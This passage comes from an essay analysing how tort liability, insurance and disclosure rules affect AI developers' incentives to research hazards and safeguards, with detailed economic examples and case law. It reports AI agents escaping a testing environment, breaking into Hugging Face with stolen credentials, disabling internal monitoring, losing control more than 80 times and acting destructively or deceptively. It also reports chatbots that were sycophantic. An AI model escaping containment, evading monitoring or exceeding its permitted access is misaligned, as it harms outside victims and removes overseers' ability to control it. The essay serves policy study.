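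Figures on safety staff and computing power would measure investment more directly. METR saw Anthropic's staffing data during its 11 weeks there, but Anthropic could remove any non-public figures before publication.

### Allegations that companies restricted research

The most specific allegation concerns social media research at Meta, which also develops AI models. In court filings made public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta over harm to young people described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. Meta's researchers, working with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

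The criticism of the method could be right, because people who give up Facebook know they have, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a company that wanted to know the answer could have designed a better study. The finding was also the kind of causal evidence that Wagner would expect a company to avoid producing. A Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in March 2026 in a lawsuit by a young user, but that verdict was about harm from its products and does not establish why Meta ended the study.

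OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that each gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, using access it had given her for recruiting and she had asked it to remove. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

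OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

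In a joint letter, the three warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside evaluators could see. About six weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, which counts against the fear that it would end their work together. NPR's reporting on the programme's limits gives some support to the fear of restricted access.

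OpenAI's three dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to share, even if the company had good grounds for all of them. An outside evaluator depends on staff to explain the data and to mention files it did not know to ask for. If employees believe that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, and nobody tells them what he did wrong, their safest course is to answer only the question asked.

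Other complaints about OpenAI are weaker evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* concerns work on the economic effects of AI, and the company denies suppressing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the Preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has split up. But the team's work may have moved elsewhere, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI now does less safety research without knowing what the former members did next.

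None of these episodes includes direct evidence that the company feared being held to a higher standard of care. Project Mercury is the closest example of research that a company might stop because of lawsuits, but the evidence of motive comes from the plaintiffs.

### Disclosures that hurt the company

Anthropic has more than once invited critics to publish bad news about it, which developers would not do if they used their control over research mainly to keep such news out of court. In February 2026 it issued a report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and it gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer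 as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone.

Anthropic also let METR examine its next report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Either review could be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, and Anthropic had already seen the first when it invited the second.

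Developers have also disclosed damaging events themselves. In July 2026, ABC News reports, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. That disclosure would make it hard for OpenAI to argue in court that a similar break-in was unforeseeable.

Developers are under some pressure to disclose break-ins, because the victim may find out anyway. Hugging Face published its own account of the July attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, according to the dates in the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Once the attack was public, any developer with a similar incident in its records could expect questions from journalists and legislators, so disclosing it first could do less damage than waiting for someone else to reveal it.

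OpenAI also disclosed incidents that an outside victim was less likely to reveal. METR notes that the company spoke at Black Hat, a security conference, about earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems. The earlier incidents could help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack was already public by then, so OpenAI could expect questions about what had happened before and after it. Disclosing a study that showed its chatbot had already harmed many users who did not know the cause would be a harder test of a developer's candour. Such a study would be closer to what the plaintiffs say Meta had.

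These examples are better documented than most of the allegations, and they show that companies that control hazard research do not always keep the findings secret. They do not show how often companies do so, because a finding kept secret would not be on the list. Disclosure also depends on what happens to companies that try it. While drafting its report on Hugging Face, METR was conscious that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions.

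### How AI developers compare with drug and car makers

A drug maker has nearly complete control over a compound it has not yet sold. Only Gilead was in a position to take TAF through human trials in 2004. But a drug maker must submit trial results to a regulator before it can sell a drug, and once the drug is on sale, any university can study the patients who take it. Car makers have less control, since anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Kierans and colleagues point out that aviation software makers must document their work throughout a program's life so that the authorities can audit it. Strauss and colleagues found no equivalent in AI development in 2025 to the independent testing and compulsory disclosure that these industries face.

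AI models differ greatly in how much outsiders can learn about them. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, study its internal workings and alter it without permission. The developer gives up most of its control over research on that model's hazards, although it may still keep the training data secret.

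Outsiders can discover many faults in a closed model by sending it questions through a public interface and studying the answers. But the developer can change or withdraw the model, which makes a study hard to repeat. The version that other companies build into their products may also lack safeguards that the developer includes in its own app, as Strauss and colleagues note, so testing one may reveal little about the other.

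Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Similar control over an unsold drug would matter less to the public, because the drug can harm few people other than trial volunteers. But an internal OpenAI model was one of several models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A developer may therefore have the most control over research on a model at a time when it can already harm strangers.

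How easily outsiders can detect a harm also depends on the kind of harm. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, much as the Dalkon Shield left injuries that women could connect to one device. If a chatbot gradually made some of its users more isolated, each user would see only her own conversations. A researcher would probably need usage records from many people over many months to detect the pattern, and the developer has those records. For harms like this, an AI developer is in much the same position as the chemical makers Wagner described.

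### Control over safeguards

Outside evaluators have gained more influence over hazard research than over precaution research. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered what the agents had done, but not OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. The later programme of embedded assessments does cover safeguards and monitoring, but assessors can only recommend changes to a closed model, and the developer decides whether to make them.

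Published work on safeguards is also scarce. In their database, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering systems, which developers put around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. Developers have an innocent reason to keep the details private, since publishing them would help people get past the filters. But the secrecy would also keep courts from learning that a better filter existed.

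Some design decisions affect both safeguards and hazard research. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed urged it to preserve the ability to monitor its advanced models closely. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack relied on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If a developer adopted a design that made this reasoning unreadable, it would lose a way of catching dangerous agents, and evaluators would find it much harder to explain an accident afterwards. Studies that depend on this evidence could not be done, even if nobody tried to suppress them.

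Outsiders can invent safeguards and try them on open-weight models, as Stephen Gass built his saw brake without a saw manufacturer's help. But they cannot easily show that a safeguard works on a larger, closed model, or how much it would reduce the model's speed and usefulness. Ryobi raised similar doubts about fitting Gass's brake to a small, cheap saw, and the jury could weigh them because both sides could examine a saw. If an AI developer raised such doubts about a safeguard for its closed model, only the developer would be able to test them.

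## Does negligence law discourage AI developers from safety research?

A developer sued over harm its model caused will have to defend the safeguards it used. Law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about whether it will also have to defend releasing a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

### What courts will ask

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to focus narrowly on whether the company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices. He compares this to a case in which an SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car.

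If Weil is right, negligence law gives a developer that follows established practice little reward for finding anything better. He thinks strict liability would encourage more investment in safety, including research on alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence law "has no purchase" when a failure comes from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. His reason is that in such cases a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

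Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, a test broad enough to cover the decision to release a model.

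Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. He cites a 2025 California law that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

He is probably right that courts can consider whether releasing a model was negligent, but they may not do so often. *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, and few commercial AI models are likely to be that bad. The American Law Institute also accepts that judges may decline to recognise a duty when a plaintiff argues that it was negligent to make a product at all.

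Even when courts judge the release, the incentive for research is limited. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $500 million and cause $600 million of expected harm. A court that weighed these figures would find the release negligent, so the developer would hold the model back. Research costing $100 million would cut the expected harm to $200 million. The release would then be reasonable, and the developer would earn $400 million after paying for the research.

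Now suppose another $20 million project would cut the remaining harm from $200 million to $100 million. A strictly liable developer would save $100 million in liability. Under negligence, the developer can already release the model without paying for the harm, so it gains nothing from the project. Ramakrishnan's reply therefore works for research that makes an unacceptably dangerous model acceptable, but Weil's objection still applies to research on models that a developer could already lawfully release.

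Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in negligence because courts can consider a model's benefits to the public, such as helping defenders find software flaws. Counting those benefits can weaken the incentive for safety research. If the model in the example brought the public another $300 million of benefits, releasing it would be reasonable even with $600 million of expected harm. The developer could then skip the first project too, unless the court was willing to judge the developer's research as well as the release.

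Weil prefers strict liability, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Still, he thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Negligence law may affect safety research through the influence it gives a company's lawyers. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that meeting or exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruinous damages, an argument that would fail under strict liability. But this argument helps most with known practices. A lawyer advising on a new research project would also have to warn that plaintiffs might use the results.

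### Would one developer's safeguard bind the rest?

The rising-standard effect depends on how quickly courts come to expect a new safeguard of every developer. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. But Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that failing to meet a standard is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable, and that meeting one is almost never a complete defence.

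Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards, which are appearing before engineers have settled on common methods or learned much from accidents. A safeguard that only one developer uses is even weaker evidence of what the industry considers reasonable, but it can show that a precaution was feasible. Osorio, for example, won his case against Ryobi by pointing to a saw brake that no major manufacturer had adopted. An AI developer could reply that a rival's safeguard would not work on its own model, or that the rival published it only after the accident.

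Uncertainty about whether courts will raise the standard weakens the rising-standard effect. In the earlier model, the company that cut its cost of care from $80 million to $40 million a unit lost $18.8 million a year because courts were certain to raise the standard. If the chance were only one in four, the company would gain about $2 million a year on average.

Slow litigation weakens the effect further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. AI changes so fast that a safeguard could be obsolete before any court required it. A developer deciding whether to fund a safeguard may therefore care more about what customers and regulators will demand next year than about what a court might eventually require.

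### When safety research pays for itself

Customers will pay for some of this research. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. A business that uses an AI agent to write software would not want such behaviour either, so research that makes the agent more reliable can both protect outsiders and increase sales.

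The increase in sales need not be large. Suppose a new way of monitoring agents would save a developer $10 million a year on its existing monitoring, but courts would then require additional monitoring that costs $60 million a year. The developer would lose $50 million a year. If it had $20 billion of annual revenue and kept half of each additional dollar as profit, a 0.5 percent increase in sales would make up the loss. A safer product could plausibly increase sales that much if customers noticed the difference.

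AI developers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect people other than their customers. Weil observes that users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, while third parties have no such leverage. A filter that stops someone from using a model to attack a hospital's computers does little for most customers and may annoy those whose legitimate requests it blocks. Competition can make this worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful.

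Customers have even less influence over what happens inside a company. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains its models and experiments on them. A company may have good reason to do this, because it cannot measure how dangerous a model is if a filter blocks every dangerous answer. But containing such tests better would cost money and slow the work, while much of the benefit would go to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

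Concern for reputation partly makes up for weak legal incentives. Ramakrishnan cites research that found lawsuits deter companies more through damage to their reputations than through the money they have to pay. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had reasons to improve its containment regardless of the standard of care. Its staff can also press for safeguards, although the dismissals in October 2026 may have made some of them more cautious about doing so.

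Negligence law probably rewards AI developers too little for researching new precautions but seldom makes them better off not finding one. The most likely exceptions are expensive safeguards that protect strangers and add nothing to the product. No known dispute at an AI company shows a developer shelving such a safeguard to keep courts from requiring it.

### Why studying hazards is riskier

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but he warns that any liability to compensate victims can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the harm they cause. He thinks this problem, which also occurs with toxic chemicals, is worse for AI. Regulators can demand tests or reports from the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, but he sees no comparable regime for AI.

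This is more serious because society relies on what developers know, and some of the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people build biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan thinks learning more about them is plausibly the most urgent task in governing AI, which makes it disturbing that tort law may hinder that work. He does not assume that developers act only out of self-interest, but thinks it would be unwise to expect much more altruism from them than from other manufacturers.

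Plaintiffs may also have trouble finding expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models. A report by the developer's own researchers could supply some of that expertise, so it would help a plaintiff more than a similar report would in an industry with many outside experts.

In Ramakrishnan's example, open-weight release makes misuse harder to trace, which could give developers a strong incentive to choose it even when it is riskier. Suppose a service that keeps records of its users would lead to $100 million of expected harm, and victims could trace half of it to the model. Open weights would lead to $200 million, but victims could trace only a tenth. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $50 million for the safer release and $20 million for the riskier one.

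Under negligence, if a jury would consider only the open release careless, the developer would still expect to pay $20 million for that release but nothing for the safer one. Negligence therefore favours the safer release, unless the open release has a commercial advantage worth more than $20 million. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to research hazards, but without the service's record of how people used the model.

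### Testing as a defence and as evidence

The lawsuits against OpenAI show how a developer's internal safety work can help either side. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint also alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by a day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for flaws.

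OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including with state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Without those tests, it would have had much less to say in its defence. The staff's alleged objections are damaging because they were that OpenAI tested too little. A developer could avoid such objections by allowing more time for testing, or could make them harder to prove by discouraging employees from writing them down.

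A test's value to a developer depends partly on whether the developer could fix any fault the test found. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages if it releases a model untested. Passing a test would cut this to $60 million, because the developer could cite the result as evidence of care. Failing would raise it to $200 million if the developer released the model anyway. A developer that could not fix the fault and would release the model regardless would benefit from running the test only if the chance of failure was below about 29 percent. Such a developer would prefer easy tests, which reveal the least about the model.

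Now suppose the company could fix any fault for $30 million, after which it would again expect to pay $60 million in damages. If the model failed the test, the company would pay $90 million in total, still less than the $100 million it would pay without testing. A cheap test would then be worthwhile however likely the model was to fail. Progress in precaution research can therefore make hazard research less financially risky for the company that does it. A developer has more reason to avoid documenting a model's behaviour when nobody knows how to correct it.

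Other plaintiffs have made claims like those in *Raine*. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Florida has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company, Action News Jax reports. The suit mentions two shootings, and OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek help.

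In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make if the company's own monitoring had flagged his conversations. But Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now look for signs of distress in users' conversations, so a jury might think that a developer that did no monitoring was careless.

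No ruling seems to have depended on a developer's internal research yet. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit over harm to a teenager, but in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle it along with four related cases. If most cases end this way, internal research will mainly affect how much developers pay to settle, and the public may never learn what difference it made.

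### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the case will not directly decide what negligence law requires, but it shows how a plaintiff can use a developer's hazard research.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Van der Merwe and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers' public warnings would make it easier to show that certain kinds of misuse were foreseeable. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could disable its monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

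But OpenAI could hardly have protected itself by knowing less, because Bonta also faults it for missing signs that its agents had escaped and for learning of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all of the incidents. He also says it answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

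In a second suit, four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They cite news reports that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which AI models acted without human intervention. A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a court or journalist who compares the totals could mistake the more careful company for the more dangerous one.

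Lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from publishing unwelcome results. In early October, after more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, it reported that its agents could disable monitoring. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the coordinated suits that eight states filed against the company on 14 October. Those suits concern its chatbot, not the attack. OpenAI published its research on supervision about three weeks after they were filed. This is good evidence that the threat of liability does not always silence a developer, although it cannot show what OpenAI decided not to study or publish.

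### Do AI laws require developers to look?

Ramakrishnan's comparison with chemicals and cars needs some qualification, because legislators have begun to limit developers' freedom not to investigate risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which he cites, require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report certain incidents. SB 53 covers dangers such as a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder or theft if a person did it.

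But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, but a victim may still need the company's research to prove her case.

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following it. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise little. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026)). A duty to report incidents is also limited because a developer can report only what it detects. KQED says Hugging Face shut down the attack against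 it, and OpenAI did not connect that attack with its own tests until days later.

The European Union's AI Act does more to require hazard research. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. Failing to look for hazards is therefore a breach in itself. Hurwitz and Lu note that the Act presumes a model complies if it meets officially adopted standards that cover the relevant requirements. This presumption clarifies what developers must test for but gives them little reason to test for anything else.

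A statutory duty to test can also affect a developer's liability for negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If the law requires a particular test, skipping it may therefore carry a greater risk of liability than failing it and fixing the fault.

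Developers are most discouraged from researching hazards that these laws do not cover, that outsiders cannot easily detect, and that the developers do not know how to fix. Gradual harm to chatbot users often fits this description, and Ramakrishnan's warning is persuasive for research on such harm. The warning is less persuasive for attacks on other companies' computers, because the victims may discover the attacks anyway and a developer that has not investigated the hazard will have a weak defence.

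## Which rules would make safety research pay?

A rule that makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause can make safety research profitable but still leave them with a reason to hide what they find. The proposed remedies differ mainly in whether they improve decisions about funding research, disclosing its results or adopting the safeguards it produces.

### Strict liability for developers

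Strict liability would encourage a developer to fund and adopt precautions, because it would have to pay for any harm that remained and would save money if a safer technique reduced that harm. Strict liability is less likely to improve disclosure, since victims may still need the developer's own research to prove that its model harmed them.

Much depends on what the rule covers. Strict products liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover harm from a model that escapes during internal testing, as Ramakrishnan points out. To cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, legislators would have to make developers liable for building and running dangerous models, and it is hard to define which models are dangerous. A model that can carry out a long cyberattack unaided might qualify, but Ramakrishnan asks whether one that only finds flaws in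 complicated code would too.

Strict liability can also leave incentives unchanged when the people who cause accidents are themselves harmed by them. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers a collision between two driverless cars in which each traveller loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. If manufacturers are strictly liable for harm to the other car, the first traveller's manufacturer pays the second traveller $25,000 and passes this on to the first traveller through its charges. The other manufacturer pays for the first traveller's own loss. Each traveller therefore treats an accident as costing $25,000, just as they would with no liability, and demands too little safety.

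Shavell's solution is to make manufacturers pay damages to the state, so that travellers bear their own losses as well as the charge. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. The problem hardly arises when an AI system harms an outsider, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan proposes moving negligence law partway towards strict liability. If an AI model did something that would be a serious crime or tort if a person did it, a jury could find the developer negligent without expert evidence of what the developer had done wrong. Many states already allow a similar inference when an ordinary product malfunctions. A careful developer could still defend itself but would lose some cases, so it would pay for some of the harm that occurs despite its care. In the earlier economic model, a company that had to pay for about half of its accidents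 would no longer be worse off for finding the safer technique.

### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra and colleagues propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability for robots that a person still partly controls. An operator who negligently causes an accident pays for it, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot was not defective. The rule is still only a proposal for robots, but it resembles strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which courts have long used.

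The manufacturer expects to pay for the accidents that careful people cannot prevent, so it would choose the efficient research budget. In the earlier example, where expected harm was 100 divided by research spending, that budget was $10 million. Buyers do not need to know which robot is safer, because expected liability raises the price of dangerous robots.

Careful operators don't pay for accidents, so they may use robots too much. The manufacturer can correct this by recording usage and charging for it. If its robots cause $10 million of expected harm in a million hours of use, a fee of $10 an hour passes that cost to operators. Liability also gives a manufacturer that is still in business a reason to update or replace old robots.

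The proposal works less well when operators or victims are careless, because the manufacturer then pays nothing. Suppose their carelessness accounts for 60 percent of expected harm. The manufacturer would pay for only the other 40 percent and would spend about $6.3 million on research instead of $10 million. This is a serious limitation for AI, where many of the worst risks involve deliberate misuse. If a user attacked a hospital with a model, the rule would seem to place liability on the user, who probably could not pay, and give the developer little reason to research better safeguards against misuse.

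The manufacturer also has a reason to build recording devices into its robots, since evidence of an operator's negligence would free it from liability. The records could help investigators understand accidents, but a manufacturer that controls them may look harder for user error than for faults in its own design. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots, which have no operator whose care the law could influence.

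### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for developers that avoid learning about risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had failed to hire such evaluators would be personally liable.

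These penalties would encourage hazard research and disclosure, but they might have to be very large. In the earlier example of an untested product, a strictly liable company expected to pay $10 million if it did not test and $60 million if it did. Even a free test would be worthwhile only if companies that had not tested owed six times the ordinary damages. If victims had a 30 percent chance of proving causation without the test, instead of 10 percent, double damages would be enough.

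The penalties also apply only after a plaintiff wins. If a court judges a developer by what it knew, a developer that never investigated the risks may win and avoid them. To prevent this, the law would have to treat the failure to investigate as negligent in itself. A developer could also hire evaluators but keep them away from the most worrying evidence, so courts would need to examine what the evaluators were allowed to study.

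Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages or penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer used, if the safeguard might have prevented it. The developer's directors and officers could also be personally liable. This would spread good safeguards quickly, but it would also strengthen the rising-standard effect, because one developer's use of a safeguard could expose the others to penalties for omitting it. The rule applies only to safeguards already in use, so a developer could avoid triggering it by not deploying an expensive safeguard it had developed. Developers would then have more reason to agree that none of them should go first, as saw manufacturers allegedly did with Gass's brake.

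Ramakrishnan himself doubts that changes to liability can fully offset developers' reasons not to investigate.

### Shared liability for catastrophes

Extra damages do little to deter a developer that could not pay even ordinary damages. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to the risk it poses, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have similar arrangements for insurance companies, whose customers can claim from a common fund if their insurer fails.

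The rule would give developers a reason to share safety research. Suppose a rival with $5 billion in assets has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm beyond the rival's assets is $975 million a year, and a developer responsible for a fifth of that would expect to pay $195 million. Giving the rival a technique that halves this risk would save the developer $97.5 million a year, compared with nothing under ordinary liability.

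But a fifth of the actual shortfall would be $39 billion, which could bankrupt a smaller developer. The suggested formula also measures size more than safety, so a developer that made its models safer without making them smaller would owe the same share. And since every developer would help pay for a catastrophe, each would have a reason to hope that nobody could prove which model had caused it.

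Friedman expects developers to monitor one another and agree on safety practices, and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that this is legal. The exemption would need narrow limits. When the German car makers cooperated on a technology that reduced harm, they agreed not to compete over how well it worked. An exemption could let firms share safety techniques without allowing agreements to limit their use.

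The rule could also make developers less careful if others paid for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that others should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He recognises that this could destroy a company that is close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology, so a legislature might allow exceptions.

### Insurance

Liability insurance gives an insurer a financial reason to prevent accidents. The insurer can inspect its customers, charge those with good safeguards less, and fund research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to avoid them. Insurance would also weaken the effect of the extra damages that Ramakrishnan proposes if it covered them.

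In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance could still improve safety at frontier developers, which do too little safety research partly because it is expensive and rivals can copy the results. A single insurer covering all of them would benefit no matter which developer used the research. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and encouraging them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

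The nuclear industry offers a precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results. Trout also cites studies suggesting that insurance has reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but may have increased routine pollution.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are less optimistic because of what happened in cybersecurity. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they report that insurers had little data on most attacks because companies did not have to disclose them. Insurers assessed customers mainly through questionnaires that missed technical details, and usually based premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less for insurance. When ransomware claims rose sharply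 in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurance sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Insurers supplied lawyers to oversee investigations, and some lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face similar problems and to help developers limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

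*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to avoid repeating those mistakes. Its authors, who include people from insurers and AI developers, want insurers to test AI agents directly, pool data on incidents and consider requiring a technical investigation before settling a major claim. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice claims data to find safer ways of giving anaesthetics. But injuries from anaesthesia are easier to notice and count than gradual harm to chatbot users, and a database of past claims may soon be out of date when AI changes every few months.

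The nuclear example is more encouraging for catastrophes, because an insurer with a few very large customers can afford to send engineers to each of them. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He also concedes that under a negligence rule, a monopoly liability insurer might invest less in prevention, since it could save money by helping its customers win lawsuits. The insurer would then have much the same problem as the developer, because it does not pay for harm still caused by a customer that courts consider careful.

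### Mandatory disclosure and outside evaluation

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become suspicious when a company publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it found a danger or never tested.

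Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company would earn $100 million if customers knew it was safe, $40 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $65 million if they knew that nobody had tested it. Under mandatory disclosure, testing raises the company's average profit from $65 million to $70 million, before the cost of the test. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that stays silent might earn $60 million, because customers suspect it of hiding a bad result. If it tests, it can disclose a good result and earn $100 million, or hide a bad one and earn $60 million. That averages $80 million, $20 million more than it would earn without testing. The company would therefore pay for a $10 million test only if disclosure were voluntary.

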